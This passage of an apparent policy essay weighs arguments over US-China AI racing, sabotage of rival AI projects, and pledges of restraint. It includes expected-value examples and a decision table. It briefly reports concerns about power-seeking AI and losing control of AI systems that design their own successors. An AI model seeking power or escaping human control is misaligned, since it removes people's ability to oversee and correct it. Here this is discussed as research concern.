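Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 25 per cent that sabotage would restrain the United States. The same numbers give a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a major war. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and Patell and Guest note that experts differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and other RAND researchers at the low end.

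If sabotage would not work, a leading state also has less to gain from reassuring its rivals, since they could do little to stop it. But rivals' fear could still do damage in other ways. Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, and The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might move against the island if it believed that American companies using those chips were close to a breakthrough. Mateusz argues that an American crash programme might also start the race that its supporters say is already under way. The second premise is therefore stronger for racing and limited sabotage than for all-out war.

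### Threats first or promises first

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the third premise, that declarations can reduce fear. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of deliberately building trust.

A rival might believe a promise of restraint and still not change its behaviour. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not it is sabotaged itself. In that situation, China would sabotage an American project even if it were certain that the United States would never do the same. If the countries are instead in the trust dilemma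 that Katzke and Futerman describe, promises could change their behaviour.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, as part of a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Washington would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others did not conclude it meant to subjugate them. Meanwhile, it would gather intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare the country to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough on their own, but sees them as a starting point for other measures.

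Mazarr's central argument draws on the Cold War, when nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first. He says that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reverse this logic by making first strikes a normal way to keep the peace. He would rather make AI systems and the rest of society so hard to cripple that an attack would look pointless.

Mazarr can afford to rely partly on promises because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps and to change the balance of power gradually. He gives several reasons:

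- Fields such as biology and strategic decision-making involve so many interacting causes, and so much chance, that greater intelligence won't bring proportionate gains.
- Discoveries take time to become useful, because scientists have to test them and factories have to make the products.
- Developers will probably need new kinds of models and more complex networks of chips, which will make progress more uneven still.

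Many small advances could still come within a few months if AI speeds up AI research. Delays in testing and manufacturing are harder to avoid.

His pledge has a weakness that gradual change would only partly fix. A state could keep a promise not to attack a rival's AI project and still dominate the rival. If the United States were ahead, China would be giving up its last means of stopping an American breakthrough, while the United States would be giving up attacks it had less need to make. China would be more likely to agree if it expected to keep up, but American chip controls are intended to stop it from keeping up.

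Mazarr's resilience plan could also alarm China. It includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make them harder to inspect. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see some kinds of protection as a drastic escalation. Backup power and spare computing capacity would be safer, because they make a country harder to cripple but don't conceal what it is doing.

Both sides want talks and inspections, but Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will accept inspectors only if the alternative is sabotage. The nuclear record gives them some support, since years of sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement. But Argentina and Brazil opened their plants to inspectors after relations had improved, and the bombing of Iran's plants left inspectors knowing less than before. Threats may help persuade a government to negotiate, but carrying them out can destroy the inspections they were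 meant to secure.

A state could also prepare for the worst, which would not require anyone to believe a pledge. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to advanced AI, whatever course it takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

### The case for keeping a lead

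Opponents of renunciation worry that a rival would exploit it, as China could if only American companies paused. This is a serious objection to an unconditional promise not to build superintelligence and, where the rival could rush its own AI development in secret, to a promise not to rush. It is much weaker against a promise not to use a lead in AI to conquer or coerce others, since a government can keep that promise while developing AI as fast as it likes.

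Racing doesn't guarantee a lead either. Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken among the dangers of a race, because at most one country can win. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress. A state could easily lose a lead of a few months during a pause, but it would also struggle to turn such a lead into lasting dominance.

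Slowing down could carry its own risk. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before very advanced AI arrives, when states may misjudge what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, with worse consequences as AI becomes more capable. A pledge to slow down would answer both concerns only if it came with much more openness.

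A pledge of restraint could also worry allies. Japan relies on American protection, and its government might read a promise never to use an AI lead against other states as a refusal to use AI in Japan's defence. American officials have long had a similar worry about promising not to use nuclear weapons first. Careful wording would help, because a promise not to threaten another state's survival would still let the United States help an ally repel an invasion.

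But allies don't necessarily want unchecked American dominance. The Cairo Review says American chip controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest with China against their will. It predicts that as the work becomes more secret, allied governments will know less and less about how close American companies are to a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be gravely concerned if a state let AI systems design their own successors, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Giving allies a real say in American projects could ease their fears of abandonment and accidents. Mueller suggests it might even reassure Beijing, if Chinese leaders thought the allies would moderate American behaviour.

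The most popular argument for a lead is that democracies would use it better. According to *Against racing to AGI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing advanced AI first. Voters, courts and a free press can restrain an American president in ways that nobody can restrain Xi. If one country is going to have a decisive lead, that is a good reason to prefer the United States.

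But the lead might not stay under democratic control. Mateusz shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that the few people in charge of the AI could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. They might also lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

It is also unclear how a democracy would use its lead to spread its values. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to achieve the political changes it wanted. Most advocates of racing say little about what the country should do after it wins. A democracy could also stay ahead to keep China from dominating it and still promise not to dominate China.

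Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of a promise to renounce AI dominance is to protect the United States from a very destructive war, though some Americans would see any such promise as a concession to an adversary. They note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability instead of the best chance of winning. If Fearon is right that AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, the United States would also be renouncing dominance it could never have achieved.

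The value of a pledge still depends on how likely war is without it. Suppose a war would be a loss of 100 for the leading state, and a pledge would give up advantages worth 3. If the pledge cut the chance of war from 10 to 5 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss by 5 and be worth making. If the chance was already only 2 per cent, even eliminating the risk would reduce the expected loss by only 2. People who expect preventive attacks therefore have the strongest reason to want a believable pledge, although Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would never believe one.

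### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is about how frightened Chinese leaders are, whether sabotage would work, how suddenly AI will change the balance of power and how likely humans are to lose control. These are factual questions that intelligence and research could in principle answer, though some of the answers may come too late to be useful.

Evidence can't settle whether American dominance would be good. Mateusz separates that question from whether dominance is possible and whether the United States could achieve it soon enough, because people who argue for racing often assume the answer to all three is yes. Delaney likewise thinks reasonable people can differ greatly over how bad a nuclear war would be for the long-term future and how good it would be to share that future with China.

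Two officials could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both think racing has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a safe world under American dominance, which they value at 100, and holding back has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a safe world shared with China. Both value every other outcome at zero.

| | Official who values a shared world at 90 | Official who values a shared world at 50 |
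|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 60 |
| Hold back | 72 | 40 |
| Choice | Hold back | Race |

Better intelligence about China's data centres would not make the two officials agree unless it changed the probabilities a great deal. Voters might have a clearer preference than either official. Delaney believes the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or would if people thought more about the danger of war.
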